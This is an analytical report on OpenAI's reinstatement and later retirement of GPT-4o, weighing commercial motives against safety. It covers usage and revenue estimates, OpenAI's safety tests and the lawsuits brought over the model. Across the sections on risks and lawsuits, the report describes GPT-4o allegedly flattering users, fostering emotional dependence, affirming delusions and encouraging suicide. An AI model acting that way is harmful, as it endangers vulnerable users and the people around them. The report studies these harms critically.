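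The rule also gave free users who missed GPT-4o a reason to subscribe. Turley described free users to Heath as "a funnel" that OpenAI could build on by offering more to people willing to pay. OpenAI has not published how many free users subscribed to get the model back, but if one in a thousand had, it would have gained about $160 million a year.

A company that wants to keep subscribers needs to watch how many of them use the old model, because that is roughly how many it might upset by removing it. OpenAI could also use that figure to see whether people had finished moving their work. The figure matters less if the aim is to respect choice, since a preference deserves just as much respect when few people share it.

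People had also built their work around models other than GPT-4o. Stern quotes a Reddit user who complained of also losing o3, o3-Pro and GPT-4.5, and with them "everything that made ChatGPT actually useful for my workflow". If OpenAI had been thinking mostly about work, it would probably have brought those models back to Plus subscribers at the same time. Instead, it started with the model that people were protesting about most loudly. But Turley told Heath that anyone who wanted the whole list would be able to turn it on in settings, so OpenAI may have meant GPT-4o to be only the first.

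People who are moving their work need a deadline to plan around. OpenAI's original plan gave Pro subscribers 60 days, a plausible length for a transition. But when OpenAI extended access to Plus subscribers, it set no end date, and GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for about six months. This is the strongest evidence against OpenAI's later explanation that users needed time to transition, at least as the main reason.

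Altman himself decided to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, according to The Verge's report on the dinner, extracted in OODA Loop's *I talked to Sam Altman about the GPT-5 launch fiasco*. The reversal took a day, which was long enough for him to read the complaints and for OpenAI to notice any jump in cancellations, but too short for the company to find out what people had been using the model for. He was probably reacting to the anger itself, as one would expect from someone trying to rescue a launch.

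The speed of the reinstatement is weaker evidence of worry than it may seem, because the decision was easy to carry out. OpenAI was still running GPT-4o for developers and for its most expensive plans, so it had nothing to rebuild. It also had an embarrassing inconsistency to correct. Edwards (2025), in *The GPT-5 rollout has been a big mess*, points out that OpenAI warns developers before it withdraws a model but had given ChatGPT users no warning.

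Given these facts, Altman probably acted so quickly because the launch had gone wrong in public, and commercial considerations probably decided who got the model back and on what terms. Respect for choice and concern for people's work may have been sincere, but neither explains those terms well.

### Did people cancel?

Some users said they were leaving. Platformer quotes a Reddit post that called the change "the biggest bait-and-switch in AI history" and ended "and I'm done". The post received 10,000 upvotes, and its author credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. But upvoting takes little effort, and people who threaten to cancel a subscription often keep it. OpenAI has not published how many subscribers cancelled that week, and no outside estimate is known.

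Heath came close to this question when he asked whether the protest had hurt ChatGPT's use and whether the numbers were falling among "the most engaged users". Turley replied that use and growth looked "great", but did not answer separately for the most engaged users or for subscribers. He also said that OpenAI has to listen to its power users directly, because the data "might not actually show their sentiment adequately".

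The closest thing to an independent figure comes from Apptopia's estimates of app use. *ChatGPT’s mobile app is seeing slowing download growth and daily use* (Perez, 2025) reports that churn, the share of users who stop using a product, fell among the app's American users between July and October and then steadied. A mass departure would have raised churn, so this is some evidence that there wasn't one.

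Apptopia's low churn figure is not strong evidence about subscribers, because they were only about one in twenty users. Apptopia would also count someone who cancelled Plus but kept using the free version as a user who had stayed. And OpenAI promised so quickly to restore GPT-4o that many people never had to decide whether to leave. We would expect low churn if few people had wanted to leave, but also if many had and the reinstatement changed their minds.

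The people who stayed were using the app less. According to Perez, Apptopia found that this decline began before Google's Gemini app took off in September, so competition from Gemini cannot explain all of it. Apptopia suggests that the novelty of ChatGPT had worn off and people now opened it only when they needed it.

### Record use despite the protest

Altman told reporters at the dinner that ChatGPT had been "hitting a new high of users every day". This claim is quite believable, though Futurism's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI screwed up* calls his boasts that evening dubious. Apptopia's estimates, which Grant published, show that the number of daily app users worldwide grew for two years until early September 2025, about four weeks after the dinner.

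If use was at a record, OpenAI did not need to bring back GPT-4o to stop a general decline, which counts against one version of the commercial explanation. But record use is almost no evidence about whether subscribers were leaving, because ChatGPT was growing so fast that a large loss among them would not have shown in the total. Heath notes that the number of users had roughly quadrupled in a year, which works out at an average of about 1.4 million more weekly users each day. Half a million subscribers could therefore have left in a single day without stopping the growth.

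The record also came too late to have influenced the decision. On 8 August, when Altman promised to restore GPT-4o, he had only a day of figures. He talked about new highs on 14 August. By then, the publicity around GPT-5 had probably drawn in curious people, and paying users who liked GPT-4o had it back.

He also said that developers' use of OpenAI's models had doubled within 48 hours of the launch. Those developers had never lost access to GPT-4o, so their enthusiasm for GPT-5 doesn't show how ChatGPT's subscribers felt.

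### What GPT-4o's users were worth

The only public figure for GPT-4o's popularity after the reinstatement is OpenAI's statement in January 2026 that 0.1% of users still chose it each day. OpenAI did not say what total it used to calculate that percentage. Fortune (2026) assumed an estimated 100 million daily users, which gives 100,000 people. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of weekly users, the number would be much higher. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* gives the weekly total as 800 million in October 2025 and 900 million in February 2026.

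Only paying customers could choose GPT-4o, and the cheapest plan that included it cost $20 a month, or $240 a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue (its latest monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) was about $20 billion at the end of 2025.

| Total number of users | 0.1% of them | Subscriptions per year | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100,000 | $24 million | 0.12% |
| 800 million | 800,000 | $192 million | 0.96% |

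The lower estimate is almost certainly too low. Each of the 800 million weekly users opens ChatGPT on at least one day a week, so the average day must have at least 800 million ÷ 7, or about 114 million, users. The real number is probably much larger, because many people use ChatGPT on several days. If the average were three days a week, ChatGPT would have about 343 million users a day, and GPT-4o would have had 343,000 daily users paying about $82 million a year.

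The percentage also understates GPT-4o's use among paying customers, because it counts hundreds of millions of free users who could not choose the model. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information reports* (2025) puts the number of Plus and Pro subscribers at about 35 million in July 2025. (Turley told Heath 20 million, but he was recalling the last figure OpenAI had published.) By that count, GPT-4o's daily users were between 0.3% and 2.3% of subscribers.

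Several other things could change the estimate. OpenAI presumably rounded its figure, so the true share could be from 0.05% to 0.15%. Some of these users paid $200 a month, and if one in twenty did, the total would be 45% higher. A daily count would also miss most people who used GPT-4o only once or twice a week. But many of GPT-4o's users would have kept their subscriptions without it. If a quarter of them would have cancelled, only a quarter of the money was at risk.

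The biggest limitation is that the 0.1% figure dates from January 2026, when a subscriber had to pick GPT-4o from a menu and OpenAI had spent five months trying to make its newer models warmer. Before 7 August 2025, GPT-4o was the default. The share who would have picked it in the week of 7 August was probably well above 0.1%, but OpenAI has never published that figure. OpenAI's revenue was also smaller then. Beebom's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users, That’s 9% of World Population* gives an annualized figure of $13 billion, so the same sums would have been 0.2% to 1.5% of revenue.

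### What it cost to keep the model

Turley acknowledged to Heath that "there's a cost with serving old models, some more than others", but gave no figure. Part of the cost comes from keeping a model loaded on a group of chips so that it can answer questions. Those chips are unavailable for other work even when few questions arrive, so a model with a small audience can cost more per answer than a popular one.

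Chips were especially scarce in August 2025, and any used to run GPT-4o were unavailable for other work. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI Can’t Get Enough Compute*, reports that OpenAI earned $1 billion in a month for the first time in July and still could not find enough computing power to meet demand. Altman said at the dinner that OpenAI had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the capacity to offer them.

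The extra cost may still have been modest. OpenAI had to keep GPT-4o running for developers anyway, and a subscriber who sent a question to GPT-4o was usually not sending it to GPT-5, so the extra cost was the difference between running the two models, plus any idle chips. Nobody outside the company knows which model was cheaper to run. Platformer reports that some users suspected GPT-5's router existed to send their questions to cheaper models. The only response from inside the company is Turley's denial that cost was a motive.

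Keeping subscribers was also profitable on average. "We're profitable on inference," Altman said, meaning that OpenAI earned more from running its models than it spent running them. Fortune (2025) relays a report that OpenAI's "compute margin", the share of revenue left after paying to run models for paying users, improved during 2025. If GPT-4o cost about as much to run as the newer models, OpenAI would have made money on most of the subscribers it persuaded to stay.

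### Why a small sum does not settle the matter

Removing GPT-4o overnight could also have cost OpenAI subscribers who never cared about the model. They might have cancelled for fear that the company would do the same to a tool they relied on. If 1% of the 35 million subscribers had left for that reason, OpenAI would have lost $84 million a year, about as much as the middle estimate of what GPT-4o's daily users paid.

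ChatGPT's paying subscribers brought in about 70% of OpenAI's recurring revenue, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report cited by Futurism. The company had far more to fear from a general loss of confidence among them than from one group leaving.

OpenAI needed that income because it was spending so much. In the first half of 2025 it took in about $4.3 billion and burned $2.5 billion in cash, according to the Reuters report in Cyprus Mail. At that rate, what GPT-4o's daily users paid in a year would have covered two weeks of the shortfall by the highest estimate and less than two days by the lowest. Altman blamed the cost of training new models for the lack of profit. *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025) reports that the company expected large losses for three more years before becoming profitable.

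A company in that position depends on investors, who pay for growth. Altman told the reporters at the dinner to expect OpenAI to spend trillions of dollars on data centers, and said it might have to devise a new way to raise the money. Turley told Heath that ChatGPT was "on track for 1 billion weekly users". It reached that number seven months later than OpenAI had planned, according to The Next Web. Platformer describes the protest as the largest user backlash in the company's history, and a long public quarrel with its most enthusiastic users would not have helped OpenAI raise money or reach a billion users.

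Competitors were also making it easier to leave ChatGPT. Zeff judged GPT-5 to be roughly level with the best models from Google and Anthropic, whereas GPT-4 had been far ahead of its rivals in 2023. Google's Gemini already had 450 million monthly users, according to Beebom. Turley told Heath that several rivals could copy ChatGPT and offer the copy to a huge audience, and that he planned as if they would succeed. Subscribers annoyed with OpenAI in August 2025 had alternatives of similar ability, though none had GPT-4o's personality.

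OpenAI would have faced some of the same anger, and had the same reasons to give way, if it had removed almost any popular feature, such as a well-liked voice or a writing tool. GPT-4o was different because so many of the people protesting were attached to it, and attached customers complain more loudly and are harder to satisfy with a substitute. Their attachment could affect OpenAI's decision even if OpenAI had never wanted anyone to become attached.

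Altman also had to decide before anyone could know how large the losses would be. On 8 August he had a day of angry posts and whatever cancellation data OpenAI had to go on; the 0.1% figure came five months later. OpenAI could still publish how many subscribers cancelled on 7 and 8 August, and how many of them returned after he promised to bring the model back.

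## What was known of GPT-4o's risks, and what harm followed?

On 4 August 2025, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed people who were delusional or growing dependent on it. Four days later, Sam Altman promised to bring the model back. OpenAI announced no new safeguards with the reinstatement, and it did not begin sending GPT-4o's most sensitive conversations to other models until September. Lawsuits blame GPT-4o for several deaths, but some of the best-known cases date from before August 2025, so the reinstatement cannot have caused them. The main case after the reinstatement is the death of Austin Gordon in autumn 2025.

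### What OpenAI knew on 8 August

OpenAI made its clearest admission in its 4 August statement about what it optimizes for, where it wrote that there had been instances where GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". It called these instances rare but gave no figure. It was still developing tools to detect distress, and it set itself the test of whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. It wrote that getting to an unequivocal yes "is our work", which implies that it had not got there yet.

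Altman wrote about attachment at more length on 10 August, two days after his promise. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* quotes part of the post. In it, he said that people's attachment to particular models feels "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology, and that it had received little mainstream attention except over the sycophantic update of April 2025. OpenAI had been tracking such attachment for about a year, so it knew of the risk before it restored the model.

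OpenAI also had reason to think that GPT-5 was safer. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which OpenAI published on 26 August, reported that GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. It also said that GPT-5 was less sycophantic and better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance, but gave no figures for either. The post came 18 days after Altman's promise, but companies normally test a model before they launch it, so OpenAI probably had similar results by 8 August. If it did, it gave subscribers access again to a model that it had measured as less safe than its replacement.

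In the same post, OpenAI said that ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later in a long conversation. OpenAI said it had learned this "over time", without giving a date. Other models shared this weakness, but it mattered especially for GPT-4o because many of the people who wanted the model back had been talking to it for months.

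On 8 August, OpenAI knew what kind of failure to expect from GPT-4o but probably not how common it was. It later built two sets of test conversations, one on emotional reliance and one on delusions, psychosis and mania, but OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that neither was available when the company released an updated GPT-5 on 15 August. Calling the failure "rare" was a guess, or at best an estimate made with poorer tools.

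### Safeguards on the reinstated model

Most of the protections that applied to GPT-4o after its return were older than the reinstatement or came weeks later.

| Date (2025) | Change | Effect on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August | Reminders to take a break in long sessions | Applied across ChatGPT |
| 8–12 August | Reinstatement for paying users | No new safeguard announced |
| September | Sensitive messages sent to reasoning models | Another model answered them |
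| September | Parental controls | Covered teenagers whose parents used them |
| 3 October | Sensitive messages sent to an updated GPT-5 | Another model answered them |
| 27 October | Emotional reliance added to standard safety tests | None, since the tests were for future models |

In his announcements of 8 and 12 August, Altman set conditions about payment and usage but did not warn of the model's risks. OpenAI could have added a warning with almost no effort by putting its own sentence of 4 August beside the model's name.

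The break reminder was a weak protection. It was a small pop-up that suggested pausing, and a user could dismiss it with one tap on "Keep chatting". Session length triggered it regardless of what the person was saying, so someone editing a novel and someone in the middle of a delusion would see the same reminder.

Some of ChatGPT's protections did respond to content. OpenAI trained its models to refuse to give instructions for self-harm and to direct people to crisis lines. Separate programs called classifiers checked the models' replies and blocked those that broke the rules. But OpenAI acknowledged that the classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a conversation was and let through replies they should have blocked. A small human team reviewed the chats of users who seemed to be planning to hurt others. OpenAI did not report people at risk of self-harm to the police, saying it wanted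 to respect their privacy.

The most substantial change came in September, when OpenAI began rerouting the most sensitive conversations away from GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes this as moving such conversations from other models to "safer models", a fairly plain acknowledgment that OpenAI did not trust GPT-4o with them. However, GPT-4o had answered them for about a month after its reinstatement.

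Rerouting also works better for some dangers than others. A classifier may recognize the words in a message about suicide, but dependence builds up over hundreds of affectionate messages, even if none of them looks alarming. A user could become more and more isolated while talking to GPT-4o without ever sending a message that triggers rerouting.

### How many people were at risk?

OpenAI published estimates for ChatGPT as a whole on 27 October 2025. About 0.07% of the people who used it in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the same share showed heightened emotional attachment. Based on 800 million weekly users, Platformer calculated that 560,000 people fell into the psychosis or mania group and 1.2 million into the suicidal planning or intent group. The groups overlap.

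Estimates of rare events are fragile, as OpenAI itself warned, because even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when almost everyone it checks is well. Suppose that 400,000 of the 800 million users really show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 80% of them finds 320,000. If it also wrongly flags just 0.03% of everyone else, it adds 240,000 people. The total of 560,000 would match OpenAI's figure, even though more than 40% of the people flagged showed no such signs and the detector missed 80,000 people who did.

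Any product with 800 million users will have some who are psychotic or suicidal for reasons unrelated to it, so the figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. But OpenAI does control how its models respond to these users.

OpenAI gave no separate estimate for GPT-4o's users. Between 100,000 and 800,000 people used GPT-4o each day in January 2026, as calculated earlier from OpenAI's 0.1% figure. At the same rates as other ChatGPT users, 150 to 1,200 of them would have shown heightened attachment, and 70 to 560 would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania. But they had chosen GPT-4o from a menu, often because they loved it, so they were surely not typical users. If heightened attachment was twenty times as common among them, it affected 3,000 to 24,000 people.

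The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, had compiled 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions by February 2026, most of them involving GPT-4o, according to the Wall Street Journal article in To Vima. GPT-4o was the default in the most popular chatbot for over a year, so it would account for many of these cases even if it were no worse than its rivals. The article also quotes Munmun De Choudhury, a Georgia Tech professor who sits on OpenAI's well-being council. She called the model "very sycophantic" and said that it kept many people "glued to it", which could be harmful.

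### How much safer was GPT-5?

OpenAI's best evidence comes from psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations. They compared GPT-4o with the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released on 3 October.

| Type of conversation | Responses reviewed | Reduction in undesired answers with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 677 | 39% |
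| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 507 | 42% |

These are relative reductions, and OpenAI did not publish the rates behind them. A 42% reduction could mean that undesired answers fell from 50 in 100 to 29, or from 10 in 100 to about 6. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were hard, so neither model would do as badly in ordinary use. Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. Random disagreements would have made the two models look more alike than they were, but OpenAI does not say whether the clinicians knew which model wrote each answer. The result does fit the independent test by Keeman and Keeman, in which newer models noticed crises more reliably than GPT-4o.

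In the same announcement, OpenAI compared GPT-5's August and October versions on an automated test of emotional reliance. The share of acceptable answers rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. The test did not include GPT-4o. The equivalent scores for delusions, psychosis and mania were 27.3% and 92.6%.

The August scores suggest that a subscriber kept on GPT-5 would also have received a bad answer in about half of the hardest conversations about emotional reliance. GPT-5's low score was partly inevitable, because OpenAI built the test around cases that its models were getting wrong. In August, people who returned to GPT-4o were giving up a model that was probably somewhat safer but still had serious faults. After 3 October they were giving up a much better one, which weakened the case for keeping GPT-4o on sale.

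The automated scores probably exaggerate the improvement. On emotional reliance, they showed bad answers falling from 49.3% to 2.4%, a drop of 95%. The clinicians found a drop of only 42% from GPT-4o, even though OpenAI considered GPT-4o worse than the first GPT-5. The tests used different conversations, which may explain part of the gap. OpenAI also used the same written guides to train the new model and to grade its answers, so the model can score very well by OpenAI's rules while a psychiatrist still finds fault with it.

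### What Altman said in October

On 14 October Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues and would relax ChatGPT's restrictions in most cases. Thirteen days later, OpenAI reported that responses falling short of its standards had become 65% to 80% less common, which means 20% to 35% of them remained. That fits "mitigate" in the weaker sense of easing a problem rather than nearly solving it. The figures were also for the updated GPT-5. The only comparable change for GPT-4o's users was that another model now took over some of their conversations.

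Altman was more direct about GPT-4o in a livestreamed Q&A in late October. Questions about the model outnumbered all others, and many came from people who feared losing it because of the new mental health protections. According to To Vima, he said some users really loved it and that it "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want". He promised that paying adults could keep it, at least for now, and said OpenAI hoped to build models people would like more.

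Altman used the past tense, so he may have meant that rerouting had dealt with the worst of the harm. Even so, he had now said publicly, as OpenAI's chief executive, that a product hurt some of its customers and that the company would keep selling it. That statement is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than the promise of 8 August, which he made in a hurry during a failed launch. By late October he had had eleven weeks to think, and OpenAI had clinicians' ratings showing that its newer model was safer.

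There are defensible reasons for the choice. Adults may accept a risk for something they value, some users credited GPT-4o with great benefits, and a second sudden removal could have hurt the users most attached to it. These reasons support keeping the model for a while with strong protections and a clear warning, but they don't explain why the warning was missing.

### Harms alleged before the reinstatement

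No court has yet tested the allegations in the GPT-4o lawsuits at trial. Some concern events before 7 August 2025, when GPT-4o was still ChatGPT's default model. Those allegations are relevant to how dangerous the model was and what OpenAI should have known, but not to what the reinstatement caused.

In the most direct claim about engagement, lawyers for the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI loosened its safeguards to keep people talking. They say that ChatGPT at first refused outright to discuss self-harm, but that on 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced that rule with an instruction to give users a space to feel "heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". They also allege that on 12 February 2025 OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its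 list of disallowed content and told the model instead to take extra care. The lawyers argue that OpenAI had come to see refusals as an interruption that shortened people's use of ChatGPT.

A court can check the wording of OpenAI's instructions, but the company's motive is much harder to establish. A company might also drop flat refusals because they leave a desperate person feeling rejected, and chats would then get longer even if that wasn't the aim. OpenAI says it had trained its models since early 2023 to refuse to give self-harm instructions and to respond with supportive, empathic language. If so, the change in May 2024 was less abrupt than the Raines' lawyers describe.

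According to the complaint, Adam's use also rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April. Looser rules could have caused the increase, but a person whose condition was getting worse might also have turned to ChatGPT more often. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI offered the family its sympathy and said the original complaint had quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal, along with what it called difficult facts about Adam's mental health and circumstances.

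Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, sued in July 2026 over conversations from February and March 2025. He alleges in Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* that GPT-4o encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ. When he wrote that he was worried he was in a "crazy delusion", it allegedly replied that doubt was "part of the journey". He survived a suicide attempt on 28 March. According to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026), he did not feel ready to read the logs until six months had passed.

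Lines's crisis came in March 2025, before OpenAI released HH, the update it later withdrew for sycophancy, on 25 April. Adam Raine had also died by then. If the allegations are true, GPT-4o was already dangerous to some people before HH, and withdrawing HH did not solve the problem, because OpenAI went back to a version from March.

Another suit, brought by the law firm Hagens Berman, alleges that GPT-4o led to a murder-suicide in which a mother and her son died. The events took place on 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5's release. OpenAI may well not have known about them when Altman made his promise.

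The harm alleged in one case may have begun before the reinstatement and continued after it. In an anonymous *Complaint* (2026) filed in San Francisco on 9 April, a woman says that GPT-4o fed her former boyfriend's delusions that powerful people were after him. When his family asked him to see a professional, the model allegedly rated him "level 10 in sanity". He also used it to produce false clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). She alleges that OpenAI's automated safety system had detected a problem by August 2025. If she is right, the company had a warning about at least one GPT-4o user around the time it restored the model.

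Her suit and the one over the killing also limit the argument that adults should be free to choose GPT-4o, because a subscriber can accept a risk to himself but cannot accept it for his mother or his former girlfriend.

### Gray v. OpenAI

Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in the autumn of 2025, almost three months after OpenAI brought GPT-4o back. His mother, Stephanie Gray, sued OpenAI and Altman in January 2026. Her lawsuit is the main case in which the alleged harm came after the reinstatement.

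Gordon started using ChatGPT in early 2023, mostly to write silly stories and make up jokes with his partner, Megan Jones. 404 Media's *Tell Everyone* describes how ChatGPT's replies to him changed. On Valentine's Day 2024, before GPT-4o existed, he told ChatGPT he loved it, just to see what would happen, and it answered, "I appreciate you too." By 2025 its answer was "I love you too." After he and Jones broke up, he told ChatGPT he wanted her back. It replied that this was a bad idea for now, and also told him, "Keep coming back here when you need."

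That sentence would comfort many people, and a friend might say it. It also invites the user to return to a product whose maker counts return visits as a sign of success. Nothing in the exchange shows that OpenAI trained the model to invite users back, but a company that wanted them to return would have had no reason to train the model not to do this.

Gray alleges that her son became emotionally dependent on ChatGPT in late 2024. He called it Juniper, and it called him Seeker. Courthouse News' *Mother says ChatGPT used son’s favorite book to encourage his suicide* reports that he was in therapy and taking medication at the time. According to Gray, in October 2025 ChatGPT turned his favorite children's book into a text that made death seem peaceful, and it encouraged his suicide even though he had said he did not want to die. He had read about Adam Raine and worried that ChatGPT was manipulating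 him too. The complaint says ChatGPT gave him a crisis line only once and suggested that the deaths he had read about might not be real. Police found his body on 2 November.

OpenAI told CBS News that the death was "a very tragic situation" and that it was reviewing the filings. A spokesperson said the company had kept improving how ChatGPT recognizes distress and guides people to real-world support, with help from clinicians. The response did not address Gray's specific claims about GPT-4o.

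Rerouting had been in place for weeks by the time of the last conversations, and Altman had announced two weeks before them that the serious problems were under control. Gray blames GPT-4o. If GPT-4o wrote the final replies, the rerouting system failed to detect that a man was in danger, although he was allegedly talking openly about whether he wanted to live. If the system did switch him to a safer model, that model failed him. OpenAI's records should show which model wrote each reply, and the answer will greatly affect how far the case counts against the reinstatement.

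Even if every reply came from GPT-4o, it would be hard to say what would have happened without the reinstatement. Gordon would have spent nearly three months with GPT-5, which by October gave about half as many undesired answers on self-harm in OpenAI's tests. That might have saved him. But by his mother's account, his dependence was already months old by August, and suddenly losing the companion he called Juniper could have been dangerous too. The reinstatement probably increased the risk to someone in his position, but one case can't show by how much, or how many others were in that position.

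Gray's claims include wrongful death, product liability and failure to warn. She wants damages and a court order requiring ChatGPT to automatically end conversations about suicide, refuse all requests about self-harm, alert emergency contacts and display prominent warnings about its psychological risks. The warnings are the easiest of these measures to defend. Automatically ending a conversation could leave a person alone in a crisis, which is one reason a company might prefer a model that continues the conversation and tries to get them help.

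Both sides could use OpenAI's statement of 4 August in arguing the failure-to-warn claim. OpenAI could argue that it told the public about GPT-4o's failings before it restored the model. Gray could answer that a paragraph in a company blog post is not a warning to a man who picks the model from a menu, and that the post proves OpenAI knew about the failings.

### The state of the cases

In February 2026 the California courts brought the state cases, including Gray and Raine, together in San Francisco as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). One judge handles the steps before trial, while each family keeps its own case. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve cases and the Wall Street Journal thirteen. The order left at least one suit for the coordination judge to consider later, which may explain the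 difference. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, from lawyers for some of the plaintiffs, describes the suits as arising from GPT-4o.

OpenAI responded on 27 February, two weeks after it retired the model, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). It asked people to "reserve judgment", saying that first filings often leave out important circumstances. That is reasonable advice, since a complaint is one side's account and the plaintiffs choose which messages to quote, but it applies equally to OpenAI's description of the Raine transcripts.

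Four private plaintiffs filed further suits in San Francisco on 14 October 2026, and Tech Justice Law (2026) expects three of those cases, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, to join the coordinated proceeding. On 1 December KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. The suit over the murder-suicide is in federal court, where a judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling did not decide whether the suit's allegations are true.

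Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026), and eight more states followed on 14 October. Their main charge is that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe, especially for children, when it was not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states also cite some OpenAI models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and create dependence. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

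The eight states that sued share the same lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical, so their suits are not eight independent findings. KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued separately in November, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and calling it a public nuisance. The states' cases may reveal more about engagement than the families' suits. A family has to connect ChatGPT to one person's death, whereas a state that alleges deception can concentrate on what OpenAI told the public and what its records showed at the time.

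## What do the retirement and the warmer successors show?

The retirement is only weak evidence against the charge of commercial pressure. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when few people still chose it, lawsuits had made it risky to keep, and newer models offered some of the same warmth, so it had little income to lose. This shows that OpenAI will withdraw a model people love under those conditions, but not that it would withdraw one that still earned a lot of money. It is harder to establish whether the newer models are as warm as GPT-4o without being as sycophantic, because OpenAI's published tests mostly measure other things.

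### The public reasons and the reported ones

In its announcement of 29 January 2026, OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because few people still used it and its successors had improved. OpenAI did not mention delusions, dependence or suicide, although it had written publicly about GPT-4o's failings in August 2025.

People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal, in the article that To Vima carried, that OpenAI was scrapping GPT-4o partly because it found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain, and that officials preferred to move users to safer models. This account is compatible with the public reasons, but a subscriber who read only the announcement would have learned that GPT-4o was unpopular without learning that officials thought it was dangerous.

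Wu quotes a public post from 6 November 2025 in which roon, a pseudonymous member of OpenAI's technical staff, called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. ("Aligned" means behaving as its developers intend.) That was one person's opinion, but twelve days later OpenAI told developers that it would retire chatgpt-4o-latest, the API version closest to the one in the app, on 17 February 2026. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February.

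The two dates are so close that OpenAI probably had a tentative retirement date by mid-November, about three weeks after Altman told a livestream audience that paying adults could keep the model for now. If so, the January usage figure did not prompt the plan, though low use in the autumn may have.

### Harm, lawsuits or low use?

Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but OpenAI's own design kept that number down, which weakens low use as a reason for retiring the model. The Journal reports that even subscribers had to select GPT-4o in a submenu for every new chat. OpenAI also kept GPT-4.5 and o3 in ChatGPT until June and August 2026, respectively, although its release notes describe them as older models with "limited usage" that only paying users could reach. OpenAI has not published their shares of use, which may have been higher than GPT-4o's. On the other hand, OpenAI retired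 GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini on the same day as GPT-4o without any comparable controversy, so the retirement was at least partly routine.

Concern about safety would explain which versions OpenAI removed first. It withdrew the version in the app and the closest one in the API, but left developers the 2024 versions, which predate the flattering updates of early 2025. OpenAI still gave chatgpt-4o-latest the usual three months' notice, although its developer policy would have allowed a faster shutdown on safety grounds. It seems to have regarded GPT-4o as an avoidable risk, but not an urgent one.

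Legal liability and safety are hard to separate as reasons for the retirement because both concern the same alleged harms. The plaintiffs' lawyers told the Journal that their lawsuits had pushed OpenAI to act. They have an interest in taking the credit, but the first suits came months before the retirement, which is consistent with their claim. The lawsuits would also explain why the announcement didn't mention harm, since the plaintiffs' lawyers would have quoted an admission in court.

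Liability is also a commercial pressure, and it pushed OpenAI towards removing the model. If OpenAI retired GPT-4o mainly to avoid paying damages, money influenced both its return and its removal. If it retired the model for safety, that would be evidence against the charge of commercial pressure, but only in proportion to the revenue OpenAI gave up, which was at most about 1% of its total. Retiring the model in October 2025, when Altman said it had been harming some users, would have been stronger evidence that OpenAI put safety first.

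### What OpenAI offered instead

The remaining explanation is that OpenAI could drop GPT-4o and keep most of the same customers because it had built a good enough substitute. The company came close to saying this. It wrote that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, giving them a better personality, more help with creative ideas and more ways to customize their replies. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, a few weeks after Turley declared his code orange about growth.

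A user picks a base style and tone, such as Friendly, and can then adjust traits such as warmth, enthusiasm and the use of emojis. This lets OpenAI offer something like GPT-4o's manner to the people who want it without imposing it on everyone else. Users can now choose a warm chatbot, whereas GPT-4o's default users got the manner that had performed best in the last A/B test.

Most people leave such settings alone, so the default personality matters more. OpenAI changed it repeatedly in 2026.

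| Date (2026) | Model | Change to the default manner |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, and better at adapting its tone |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | "More measured and grounded in tone" |
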